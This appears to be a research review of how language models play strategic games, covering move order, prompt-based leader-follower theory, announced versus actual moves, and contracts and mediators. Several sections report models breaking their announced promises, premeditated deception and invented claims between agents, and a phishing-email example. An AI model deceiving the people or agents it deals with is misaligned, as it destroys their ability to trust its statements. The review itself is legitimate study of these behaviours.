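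The first player almost always won their multi-turn version of the ultimatum game, in which two players split $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. But the first player also held the money at the start. In the third game, a seller who valued an object at 40 faced a buyer who valued it at 60. The seller always opened, and most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50. Speaking second may have helped the buyer, or buying may just have been easier for these models. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to let the buyer open in half of the games. (First offers can also bias later ones, which the section on simulated markets takes up.)

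In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied which player spoke first while keeping the game the same. Claude 3 Opus played both sides of Battle of the Sexes after one, two or three rounds of negotiation. The researchers report no significant change in the moves the players chose.

This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because Hua and colleagues ran ten games per setting and judged the result from a chart, without a statistical test. Suppose the players had met at one player's favourite event in 8 games out of 10 when that player opened, and in 5 out of 10 when the other did. Even if order made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so ten games per setting could not reliably distinguish a large effect from none.

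Hua and colleagues expected speaking order to have no effect, since ideally neither speaker should be better placed to persuade the other. But announcing a favourite event is credible in this game, so in theory the first speaker could gain as much as a leader does. If a larger experiment also found no effect, that would suggest the second speaker does not treat the opening statement as final.

The talk itself affected play. The players coordinated more often in Battle of the Sexes as the number of negotiation rounds grew, and they moved towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though a promise to cooperate is not credible there.

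In *NomicLaw* (2025), a study in which groups of models propose and argue over rules, the first proposer's rule ultimately prevailed in 12% of runs in mixed groups and 25% in groups built on a single model. Whether 25% shows an advantage to proposing first depends on how many proposals were competing. If there were four equally strong proposals, the first would prevail 25% of the time by chance.

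### Reading the opponent's strategy

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on what a player knows about its opponent. It uses a program, also called GENSTRAT, that generates new two-player, zero-sum card games with betting and hidden cards, in the style of poker. Because each game is new, a model can't have memorised its solution.

Three models wrote complete strategy programs for both seats in 20 of these games. Other models then played against the programs. In the disclosed condition, the prompt described step by step how the program would play. In the hidden condition, three of the same models faced the programs without that description, on identical deals of the cards. No model played against programs it had written.

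Disclosure raised the models' margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.1 in the study's main tournament. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87 chips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.90 and Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.45, but only GPT-5.4's gain is statistically significant on its own.

For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is the worst response and 1 the best. Scores can slightly exceed 1 because of luck in the deals. The 95% intervals are in brackets:

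| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 (0.82 to 1.28) | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.90) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.25) | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.84) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.72) | 0.53 (0.24 to 0.79) |

A model that reads a description of its opponent's strategy is in the position of a follower whose leader has committed to a mixed strategy. It knows the opponent's rule but not the hidden cards or the next random draw. The theory of commitment assumes that a follower will play a best response, and the two stronger models came close to doing so when they had the description. Llama did no better with the description than without it on these five games.

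A follower's mistakes can greatly reduce what a leader gains from committing. In Conitzer's game with rows U and D, committing to play D with probability 0.51 would earn the leader an average of 2.49 if the follower always replied correctly, but only about 1.55 if the follower did so 53% of the time. The 53% is illustrative, since a score of 0.53 in a card game doesn't translate directly into an error rate elsewhere.

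The best responses would have gained little if the programs had played their equilibrium strategies, because a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by committing to its best mixed strategy, even when the opponent knows it. A program should therefore play its equilibrium strategy if others are likely to read it, and can take more risks if they are not.

On 27 card games that Shadarevian and colleagues solved exactly, five frontier language models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. The models typically did not randomise as an equilibrium player would, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In rock-paper-scissors, such a player would lose every round to an opponent that knew its answer. In the card games, an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the best models' predictability, provided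 they otherwise played at equilibrium. The hidden cards probably help, since even a fixed rule leads to different bets with different hands.

Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so the experiment did not test whether a model could work out a hidden strategy through repeated play. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) comes closer to testing this with a hide-and-seek game that has the same structure as matching pennies. The opponents were programs that form beliefs about the other player from its past moves, so the researchers knew each program's exact beliefs at every point.

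When given the history of a game and asked for its next choice, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions. When also told what the opponent currently believed about its next move, it chose the best action in 52 of 54. Asking the model to work out that belief for itself did not reliably improve its forecasts. Its estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

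Xie and colleagues saw a similar gap in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they had trained to forecast what these programs would do. Its forecasting error more than quadrupled when they removed the description of the opponent's type and settings. In both studies, the models used information about an opponent well when given it. An agent is therefore better protected against current models if it keeps its strategy private, although a private strategy can still be predictable, as GPT-4o mini's preference for rock shows.

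### When players can choose only a prompt

In standard theory, a player can choose any move or mix of moves. Someone who has a language model play for them instead chooses a prompt, which the model turns into behaviour. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) adapts leader-follower theory to this situation.

The leader has private information and picks a prompt *x*. Its model produces a message *m*, with probabilities that depend on *x* and the private information. The follower reads *m* and picks its own prompt *y*, and its model produces an action *d* in the same way. The payoffs depend on *m* and *d*. Neither side can change how its model responds to a given prompt, so each is limited to the behaviour that its available prompts can produce.

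In equilibrium, the follower picks the prompt that maximizes its expected payoff given the message it has read. The leader picks the prompt that maximizes its own expected payoff, given how the follower will respond. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) represents this equilibrium as one prompt for the leader and a rule that assigns the follower a prompt for every possible message.

This assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and private information, how the follower selects its prompts, and how likely the follower's model is to produce each action. The leader must also trust the follower to find its best prompt. A company negotiating with another company's agent would rarely know any of this.

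Conitzer's game shows how much the limit to prompts can reduce the leader's payoff. Suppose the message is the leader's move, U or D, and the leader's best prompt makes its model play D 95% of the time. The follower sees the move before replying, so the leader averages 1.95, slightly less than the 2 it would get if its model always played D.

If the follower saw the leader's prompt but not its move, and knew how the leader's model responds to that prompt, the leader would in effect have committed to a mixed strategy. The leader's best prompt would then produce D just over half the time. Vidler and Walsh's results suggest that such a prompt may be hard to find, since telling GPT-4o mini to choose randomly made it more predictable. The leader could avoid this problem by asking its model for the probabilities and having an ordinary program pick the move at random using them.

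Zhu also defines an equilibrium for a leader that doesn't know how the follower will respond. The leader considers a family of possible models of the follower, adopts the one closest to the follower's actual behaviour, and picks the best prompt against it. Because closeness is averaged over the messages the leader sends, the leader can remain wrong about messages it never sends. In Conitzer's game, a leader that always plays U will learn that the follower answers with L. It may still believe that the follower would also answer D with L, and so never try D, which would earn it 2.

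Zhu illustrates the framework with a phishing attack, in which the leader's model writes an email to a professor and the follower's model decides whether to click on the link. Zhu assumes that the leader's model writes the intended email with probability 0.94 and that the follower's model clicks on the link in that email with probability 0.27, so the attack succeeds about 25% of the time. The framework describes how such games could work, but it has not yet produced measurements of how models play them.

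### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to take a single payoff matrix and have the same language model play it simultaneously, as leader and as follower. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and the small games from the theory section would suit it well, because theory predicts a different pattern for each. The table gives the row player's payoff when both players choose well and a leader can commit only to a single move:

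| Game | Simultaneous | Row player leads | Row player follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2/3 (mixed equilibrium) | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conitzer's game (U and D) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bagwell's game (S and C) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A model that correctly accounts for move order should switch from U to D in Conitzer's game and from C to S in Bagwell's when it leads. It should defect in every version of the prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates more when it leads, the cause may be an expectation that the other player will cooperate in return, or it may be the wording of the prompt.

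The referee would need to change only whether it shows the first move to the second player. The model should first play as leader against a program that always makes the best reply, so that its score doesn't depend on a follower's mistakes. To test the model as a follower, the referee can show it each possible opening move in a separate call, including moves that a sensible leader would avoid. Games between two models can follow once the experimenter knows which role is difficult for each model.

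Another condition would separate the effect of timing from the effect of what the players know. The prompt would say that one player has already chosen, but would not reveal the choice. Standard theory predicts the same play as in the simultaneous game. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) gives a different prediction for the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two players each claim a sum of money and the one with the lower claim gains at the other's expense. In the study's version, both should claim 4 if they choose at the same time. If the first player instead acts as though the second could see its hidden claim, as the paper hypothesizes, the first would claim 8 and the second 7.5. If language models do something similar, telling a model that it is "moving first" could change its play even when the payoffs and what each player can see stay the same.

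Further conditions could test commitment to a mixed strategy and imperfect observation of the leader's move. In Conitzer's game, the referee could tell the follower that the leader will play D with probability 0.51, then draw the leader's move with that probability. A capable follower should answer R. In Bagwell's game, the referee could report the leader's move correctly 99 times in 100. If the leader kept playing S and the follower kept matching it, slight noise would not have destroyed the advantage of leading.

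The experimenter should also vary the payoffs and the labels. Hua and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus played the prisoner's dilemma differently when they changed the payoffs without changing the equilibrium, and Llama's preference for the letter A could be mistaken for a preference about whether to move first. Ten games per condition are far too few. An experiment needs about 170 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in how often a model picks a move.

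## Announced moves and whether models keep to them

Talk changed how models played in the negotiation experiments above, even when a promise was not credible. Those experiments did not test whether each model then made the move it had announced, but several studies from 2026 did.

The meaning of a deviation depends on the game. Two of the studies use the same six:

| Game | Each player chooses | Each player gets |
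|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | Enjoyment of its own dish minus an equal share of the bill |
| El Farol Bar | To go or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going if half or more do, 0 for staying home |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | To volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the Commons | To catch 0 to 5 fish | Its own catch, or 0 if the total exceeds three fish per player |
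| Public Goods | To contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens it keeps plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | An effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group minus 2 times its own |

In Weakest Link, a player who announces an effort of 5 wants to follow through if the others believe it and match it, so the announcement is credible. The dominant move is to order the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma and to contribute nothing in Public Goods. In theory, a player who announces any other move in those two games will deviate from the announcement.

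### Announcements assigned by the researchers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on one-shot versions of these games with three to five players, only one of which was a language model. They assigned an announcement to every player, including the model, and tested every strategically different combination of announcements. For each combination, they asked the model for its actual move five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models deviated from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

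Some of these deviations did no harm. Suppose three players share the lake, which collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The model has announced a catch of 2, and the other two have announced 4 each. If they all keep to that, the lake collapses and everyone gets 0. If the model catches 1 instead, it gets 1 and the others get 4 each.

To separate cases like this from free-riding, the researchers sorted deviations into four classes. They compared the results of deviating with those of keeping the announcement, assuming the other players kept theirs. They measured the group's result differently in each game, for example by the size of the bill in the Diner's Dilemma.

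| Class | Deviating player's payoff | Group's result | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Each rate covers only the scenarios in which that class of deviation was possible, so the four rates don't add up to 100%. "Sabotage" may be too harsh a name for the last class. A player who announces that it will volunteer and then doesn't is gambling that someone else will, and this counts as sabotage if no other player has announced that it will volunteer.

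Shi and colleagues conclude from the first two rates that most models are more willing to deviate when doing so harms nobody. But the two classes of deviation mostly occur in different games. All profitable deviations are selfish in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, and all are win-win in the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol Bar. The difference in rates could therefore be due to the games as much as to reluctance to harm others. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini made nearly every selfish deviation available in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods.

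The overall deviation rate of 56.6% should also be compared with chance. An agent that ignored its own announcement would still match it half the time in a game with two moves and one time in six in a game with six. With three games of each kind, it would deviate 66.7% of the time on average. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly that rate, with 50% in nearly every two-move game and 83% in the six-move games. It seems to have ignored its announcements altogether rather than tried to deceive, because a deceptive player would have had to take them into account. Qwen3-30B was the clear exception, deviating only 29.4% of the time overall and never in Public Goods, even though deviating would usually have raised its payoff.

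The models' stated reasoning is consistent with this. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations for awareness of the broken announcement. In just under half, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change. Together, these two groups made up 21% of deviations for Qwen3-235B, the lowest share, 85% for GPT-5-mini, and 89% for GPT-5-nano, the highest. Shi and colleagues' counts show that only four of the nine models usually broke promises without stated awareness, although they write that most did.

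A model's reasoning may leave out the announcement because the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so the omission is weak evidence. Some of the deviations may also be recording errors or slips. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's reasoning supports keeping its announced catch of 0 fish, but the recorded move is 5.

The larger problem is that Shi and colleagues assigned the promises to the models, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model has less reason to keep a promise it didn't choose to make, so it is at least as plausible that it would break an assigned promise and keep its own.

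### Announcements the models chose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds, and every round had four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan. It states the move it intends to make, what it will announce, and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their moves in a fixed order, and each sees the announcements before its own.
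3. Each agent sees all the announcements, along with its own plan, and privately chooses its final move.
4. The referee reveals all moves and payoffs. Each agent then rates how far it trusts each of the others, from 1 to 5, and writes a short note. The ratings and notes go into its next planning prompt.

The agents speak in turn but choose their final moves at the same time. A deviation counts as premeditated if the agent planned one move, announced another, and then did not make the announced move.

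The table covers groups of five copies of the same model. It shows how often agents deviated and, in brackets, the share of those deviations that were premeditated. Each cell is based on about 1,000 final moves.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
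| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (none) | 25.0% (75%) |

Deviation rates varied widely across games for each model, from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, 0% to 61.9% for Claude and 10.1% to 98.6% for Llama. A deviation rate from one game is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will do in another. The paper's abstract and conclusion give the range for a single model as 0% to 98.6%, but this combines Claude's minimum with Llama's maximum.

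GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke their announcements least often in Weakest Link, as expected in a game where announcements are credible. Claude agents announced and made the maximum effort every time, and each earned the highest possible payoff, 5 a round. GPT-5.2 agents also kept most of their announcements, but their efforts earned them only 0.62 a round.

The Volunteer's Dilemma shows how announcements can make a group worse off. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents deviated from their announcements and every agent got −5. That payoff means nobody volunteered in any of the 20 groups, so nearly all the agents had announced that they would volunteer and then didn't. Staying out is the best response if the others will volunteer, since it gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Each agent seems to have relied on the others' promises while breaking its own. Claude groups had the same outcome in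 the first round, though only 60% of their agents had promised to volunteer.

Llama groups made a similar mistake in the El Farol Bar game. Almost all the agents announced that they would go, and then almost all stayed home and got 0. Two of them could have gone and earned 10 each.

### How deviations changed over ten rounds

Some models deviated less often from their announced moves once they had seen the results. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents deviated in every case in the first round, 6% of the time in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 agents deviated at least 90% of the time in every round. In Weakest Link, the rate fell from 57% to 11% for GPT-5.2 and from 72% to 10% for Llama. The only clear increase was GPT-5.2's in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% in the first round to about a third from the fourth onwards.

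Agents sometimes deviated less from their announced moves without cooperating more. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time in all ten rounds, and they reduced their deviations by changing their announcements to match their orders.

The three models followed different patterns in Public Goods. With five players and these rules, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so contributions can be calculated from payoffs. GPT-5.2's deviation rate fell from 97% to 5%, but its average contribution never exceeded 1 token out of 5 and ended near zero. Claude's deviation rate fell from 100% to 8%, and its average contribution rose from zero to about 2 tokens. Llama's deviation rate stayed between 83% and 91%, while its average contribution fell from about 2 tokens to 0.4.

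By the end, GPT-5.2 and Claude are both predictable, but Claude is the better choice for an opponent that wants contributions. The trust ratings measure only predictability, because they rate whether a player follows through.

### A worked example: the Diner's Dilemma

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If one diner orders the expensive dish and four order the cheap one, the bill is 16 and each pays 3.2, so the diner with the expensive dish ends up with a payoff of 6.8 and the others with 1.8 each.

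| Orders | Each cheap order gets | Each expensive order gets |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | 3 | |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| Five expensive | | 2 |

A diner that switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and pays 1.2 more, so it comes out 3.8 ahead whatever the others order. Each of the others also pays 1.2 more. An enforceable fine of more than 3.8 for breaking a promise to order the cheap meal would remove the incentive to switch. The next section covers enforceable agreements.

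GPT-5.2 and Llama agents deviated from their announcements almost equally often in this game, but the Llama agents earned more. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap orders and placed expensive ones, earning 2.00 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each, almost the full 3. They would have earned only 2 each if they had kept to their announcements. They still gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, since none of them had done what it announced.

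An agent that often orders cheap earns little when the others order expensive. When Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four Claude agents and had it announce first, it earned an average of 0.02 a round while the Claude agents earned 2.62. If the Claude agents always ordered expensive, the Llama agent would get −1.8 for ordering cheap and 2 for ordering expensive, so its average implies that it ordered cheap in about 52% of rounds. The Claude agents would then average about 2.62, which matches the result.

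In the reverse arrangement, a single Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 5.99 of a possible 6.8, while the Llama agents earned 1.95. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, all agents earned about 2.

The Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last than when it announced first, earning −0.10 among Claude agents. Announcing last let it hear the other announcements before making its own, but gave it no extra information when it ordered, because every agent sees all the announcements before choosing its final move. Ordering cheap was also the worse choice whatever the agents announced. The Llama agent ordered cheap in about 56% of rounds when it announced last, slightly more often than when it announced first, and this lowered its payoff.

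### Do models read announcements differently?

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama loses because it acts as if announcements were commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding "cheap talk". Llama therefore orders the cheap option when the others announce that they will, but the others order the expensive one regardless of what they announced.

The detailed results do not fit this account very well. When the Llama agent announced first, the Claude agents around it deviated from their own announcements only 14% of the time. They nearly always ordered expensive, so they must have announced cheap in about 14% of cases. The Llama agent lost most of its money to diners who had truthfully told it they would order expensive.

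GPT-5.2 agents in the same position deviated 79% of the time, so they mostly promised to order cheap and then didn't. If false promises had misled Llama, it should have ordered cheap more often among GPT-5.2 agents than among Claude agents. When Llama announced first, it ordered cheap less often among GPT-5.2 agents (about 31% of rounds) than among Claude agents (about 52%). When it announced last, the two rates were similar (about 58% and 56%).

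The researchers also measured compliance, meaning how often one agent's final move matched another's announcement. The Claude agents complied with Llama's announcements 80% of the time, and Llama complied with theirs 55% of the time. However, the measure cannot distinguish an agent that follows an announcement from one that happens to make the same move. Llama often announced expensive, and the Claude agents were going to order expensive anyway, so their higher rate does not show that they were more trusting.

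A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order cheap whatever the others announce, though somewhat less when they order expensive. That would explain both the 2.99 among its own copies and the 0.02 among Claude agents. But neither explanation predicts the result for two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents, where Llama came out well ahead, with 4.38 against 1.53. The researchers do not discuss this result. Llama's play in the El Farol Bar game also looks more like trust, since staying home makes sense for an agent that believes the others are going.

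To test whether Llama relies on announcements, an experimenter could have it play with four scripted diners who always order the expensive meal, and vary only what they announce. If Llama ordered the cheap meal more often when the others announced cheap orders, it would be relying on their announcements.

Whatever the cause, the payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, so the Llama agent did not learn to close them. Gaps in the other games were usually smaller, but in the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent playing with four Llama agents earned 7.40 when it announced first, while the others earned almost nothing. That gap did not directly harm the Llama agents, because they had stayed home and left the bar empty.

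### How much the prompts and plans explain

Both studies instruct the model to maximize its payoff. In a game with a dominant move, an agent that announces cooperation can keep its word only by disobeying that instruction. Pal and colleagues, whose work on repeated games appears above, found that a single sentence about maximizing points turned three models into near-constant defectors. The deviation rates therefore describe models told to pursue a score and may not apply to an agent that a user has asked to be honest. Shi and colleagues leave it to future work to test prompts that explain what an announcement means.

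Neither study ran the same games without announcements, so they cannot show whether announcements changed the models' final moves. The studies also had no human players, so the comparison with human promise-keeping has to come from other experiments.

About 79% of deviations across all the same-model groups were premeditated (65% for GPT-5.2, 74% for Claude and 93% for Llama), but the prompts may have raised these figures. The planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will announce, which suggests that the answers might differ. The prompt for the final move then repeats the agent's plan and asks for its "ACTUAL action". An agent that reads its own plan just before it moves is more likely to carry it out. Leaving the plan out of the final prompt could show how much this matters.

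A model's announcement can also differ from its plan because the model has revised the plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced a different move from the one it had planned in 19.7% of cases, possibly in response to earlier announcements. It then made the move it had announced in all but 1.3% of cases.

Shi and colleagues call their measure *self-reported* premeditation because a written plan may not show what produced the move. Their introduction reports premeditation above 96% for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar game, but their detailed breakdown of its moves contradicts this, giving about 32%.

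Asking models for a private plan might cause some of the deviations. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, *Effect of private deliberation* (Poje, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) found that private deliberation increased strategic deception. That earlier study had no public announcement stage, so it could not measure broken announcements. Running the same announcement games with and without private plans would test whether planning contributes to the deviations.

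### When agents can stay silent

An agent in these games has to announce a move every round, so if it would rather keep its intentions private, it must either reveal them or announce something false. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked whether this kind of protocol causes the high rates of premeditation. They ran a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources for a settlement and could write freely to one another. The agents received their goals as part of a story, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy.

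The agents still deceived one another, most often when their goals were aligned. Deceptive messages made up 28.65% of the total when all the agents had aligned goals, 21.65% when their goals were competitive and 19.31% when they were mixed. The gap between aligned and competitive agents was larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity instead of per message, because competitive agents withdrew from the conversation and hoarded resources. Invented claims became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran short of resources.

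Premeditation depended heavily on the agents' goals. About 19% of the deceptive rounds were premeditated among aligned agents, compared with about 80% among competitive agents, and the rest were impulsive. In between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents had planned to withhold information and sent no deceptive message.

These results suggest that the protocol affects the form deception takes, and that an agent forced to speak may announce something false when it would otherwise have stayed silent. They don't show that the protocol causes premeditation, since competitive agents planned most of their deception without any prompt that mentioned strategy. Withholding doesn't count as a deviation here, because an agent that announces nothing has no announcement to break. A low deviation rate is therefore weak evidence of openness when agents can stay silent.

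GPT-5.4 was the only model in the experiment, and other models may use silence differently.

### Where announcements help

Announcements should help most when players want the same outcome but are unsure of one another. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a Stag Hunt in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. Otherwise the stag hunters get nothing. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the others do.

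Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that all three other players will hunt it too. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to join. An announcement can make a player that confident, and it is credible here because a hare hunter gains nothing by persuading the others to hunt the stag.

Madmoun and Lahlou let each player broadcast a single word before choosing. In groups of four different models, the share of stag choices rose from 0% to 48.3%. The researchers do not report how often all four players in those groups chose stag together, which determines the payoffs. If each player had independently chosen stag 48.3% of the time, all four would have done so in about 5% of rounds, and the stag hunters would have averaged 1.1 points, compared with 3 for a hare.

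Groups made up of two pairs of related models chose the stag 52.2% of the time without messages and 50.0% with them. But the paper reports that, with messages, these groups coordinated perfectly and earned the maximum of 30 points over three rounds, which would require choosing the stag every time. The two results contradict each other, so the findings for these groups are hard to use.

The same researchers tested messages in a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish one another. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them among the four players. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Players in a group that never contributed or punished would have earned 200 each. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets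 for exploitation and punishment.

When the researchers raised the multiplier to 4, messages increased contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly. At that multiplier, a player gets back a full token for each one it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing. At 1.6, it gets back only 0.4 of a token. Messages increased contributions at both multipliers but increased payoffs only at 4, where the players' interests no longer conflicted.

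Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found benefits in games of conflict as well. They had four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play four two-player games for ten rounds, with or without one-sentence messages. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, in which cooperating is the dominant move. Both messages arrived before either player moved.

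Players switched moves between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also settled mostly on cooperation, and payoffs rose in all four games. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 42% to 72% of rounds.

Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story. They increased it in five, all of which used stories about social or team situations. Two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, account for most of the average drop. Without messages, these models alternated between the two moves almost every round, even in Harmony, where that roughly halved their payoff. The messages may have reduced switching by disrupting this pattern rather than by acting as promises.

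A follow-up experiment gives some support to that reading. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue." For Falcon 3, the irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 4.8 percentage points, about as much as the real message did (4.4). For Qwen, the real message reduced it by 12.9 points and the irrelevant text by 7.4. When the irrelevant text was presented as a message from the partner, Qwen's expected switching rose by 8.2 points, so Qwen responded to what its partner appeared to have written. Lorè and colleagues do not report how often players did what their messages announced, so the study can't show whether the steadier play came from kept promises.

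## Binding commitments: contracts, mediators and readable programs

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a binding commitment can remove the gain from breaking a promise to cooperate. Players can commit by signing a contract, letting a mediator move for them, or submitting programs that read each other. These tools can also enforce threats, so easier commitment doesn't help every player in every game.

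### Three ways to change the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign an agreement that a lone defector must pay the other player 2:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
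| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. If both players cooperate, neither pays, but someone must be able to collect the payment if one of them defects.

Each player can either move for itself or delegate its move to a mediator, whose rule is public. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 2, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than moving for oneself.

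In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

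None of these arrangements guarantees cooperation. If each player expects the other to reject the contract, refuse to delegate or submit a program that always defects, mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with two non-binding mechanisms, repetition and reputation. Yocum and colleagues (2023) and Yan and colleagues (2024) had already given language model agents contracts, but did not compare contracts with other mechanisms.

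The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma above, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest without knowing whether the other will share the returns. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and tested every combination of models three times.

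The four mechanisms worked as follows:

- Repetition: the same players met again with an 80% chance of another round, and saw the results of the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: each player proposed a rule for the mediator. The players voted for every proposal they approved of, and could then delegate to the winner.
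- Contract: the players proposed and voted in the same way, but on payments between players that depended on their moves. They could then accept or reject the winning contract.

The referee carried out the mediator's moves and the contract's payments, so both were binding commitments in the sense used here.

The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, calculated from their average payoffs. A share of 0% corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% to the payoff when everyone cooperates.

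| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

Averaged over the four games, agents achieved 80% of the possible gain with contracts, nearly 70% with mediation, 59% with repetition and 7% without any mechanism. Most of the cooperation without a mechanism came from GPT-4o, the oldest model. Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did almost as well as either binding mechanism, so an agent that expects to meet the same partner again may not need a contract.

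Cooperation fell when partners changed. The average gain dropped from 59% with repetition to 32% with reputation, and to 23% when the models saw the longer records. The models failed to reward partners with good records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

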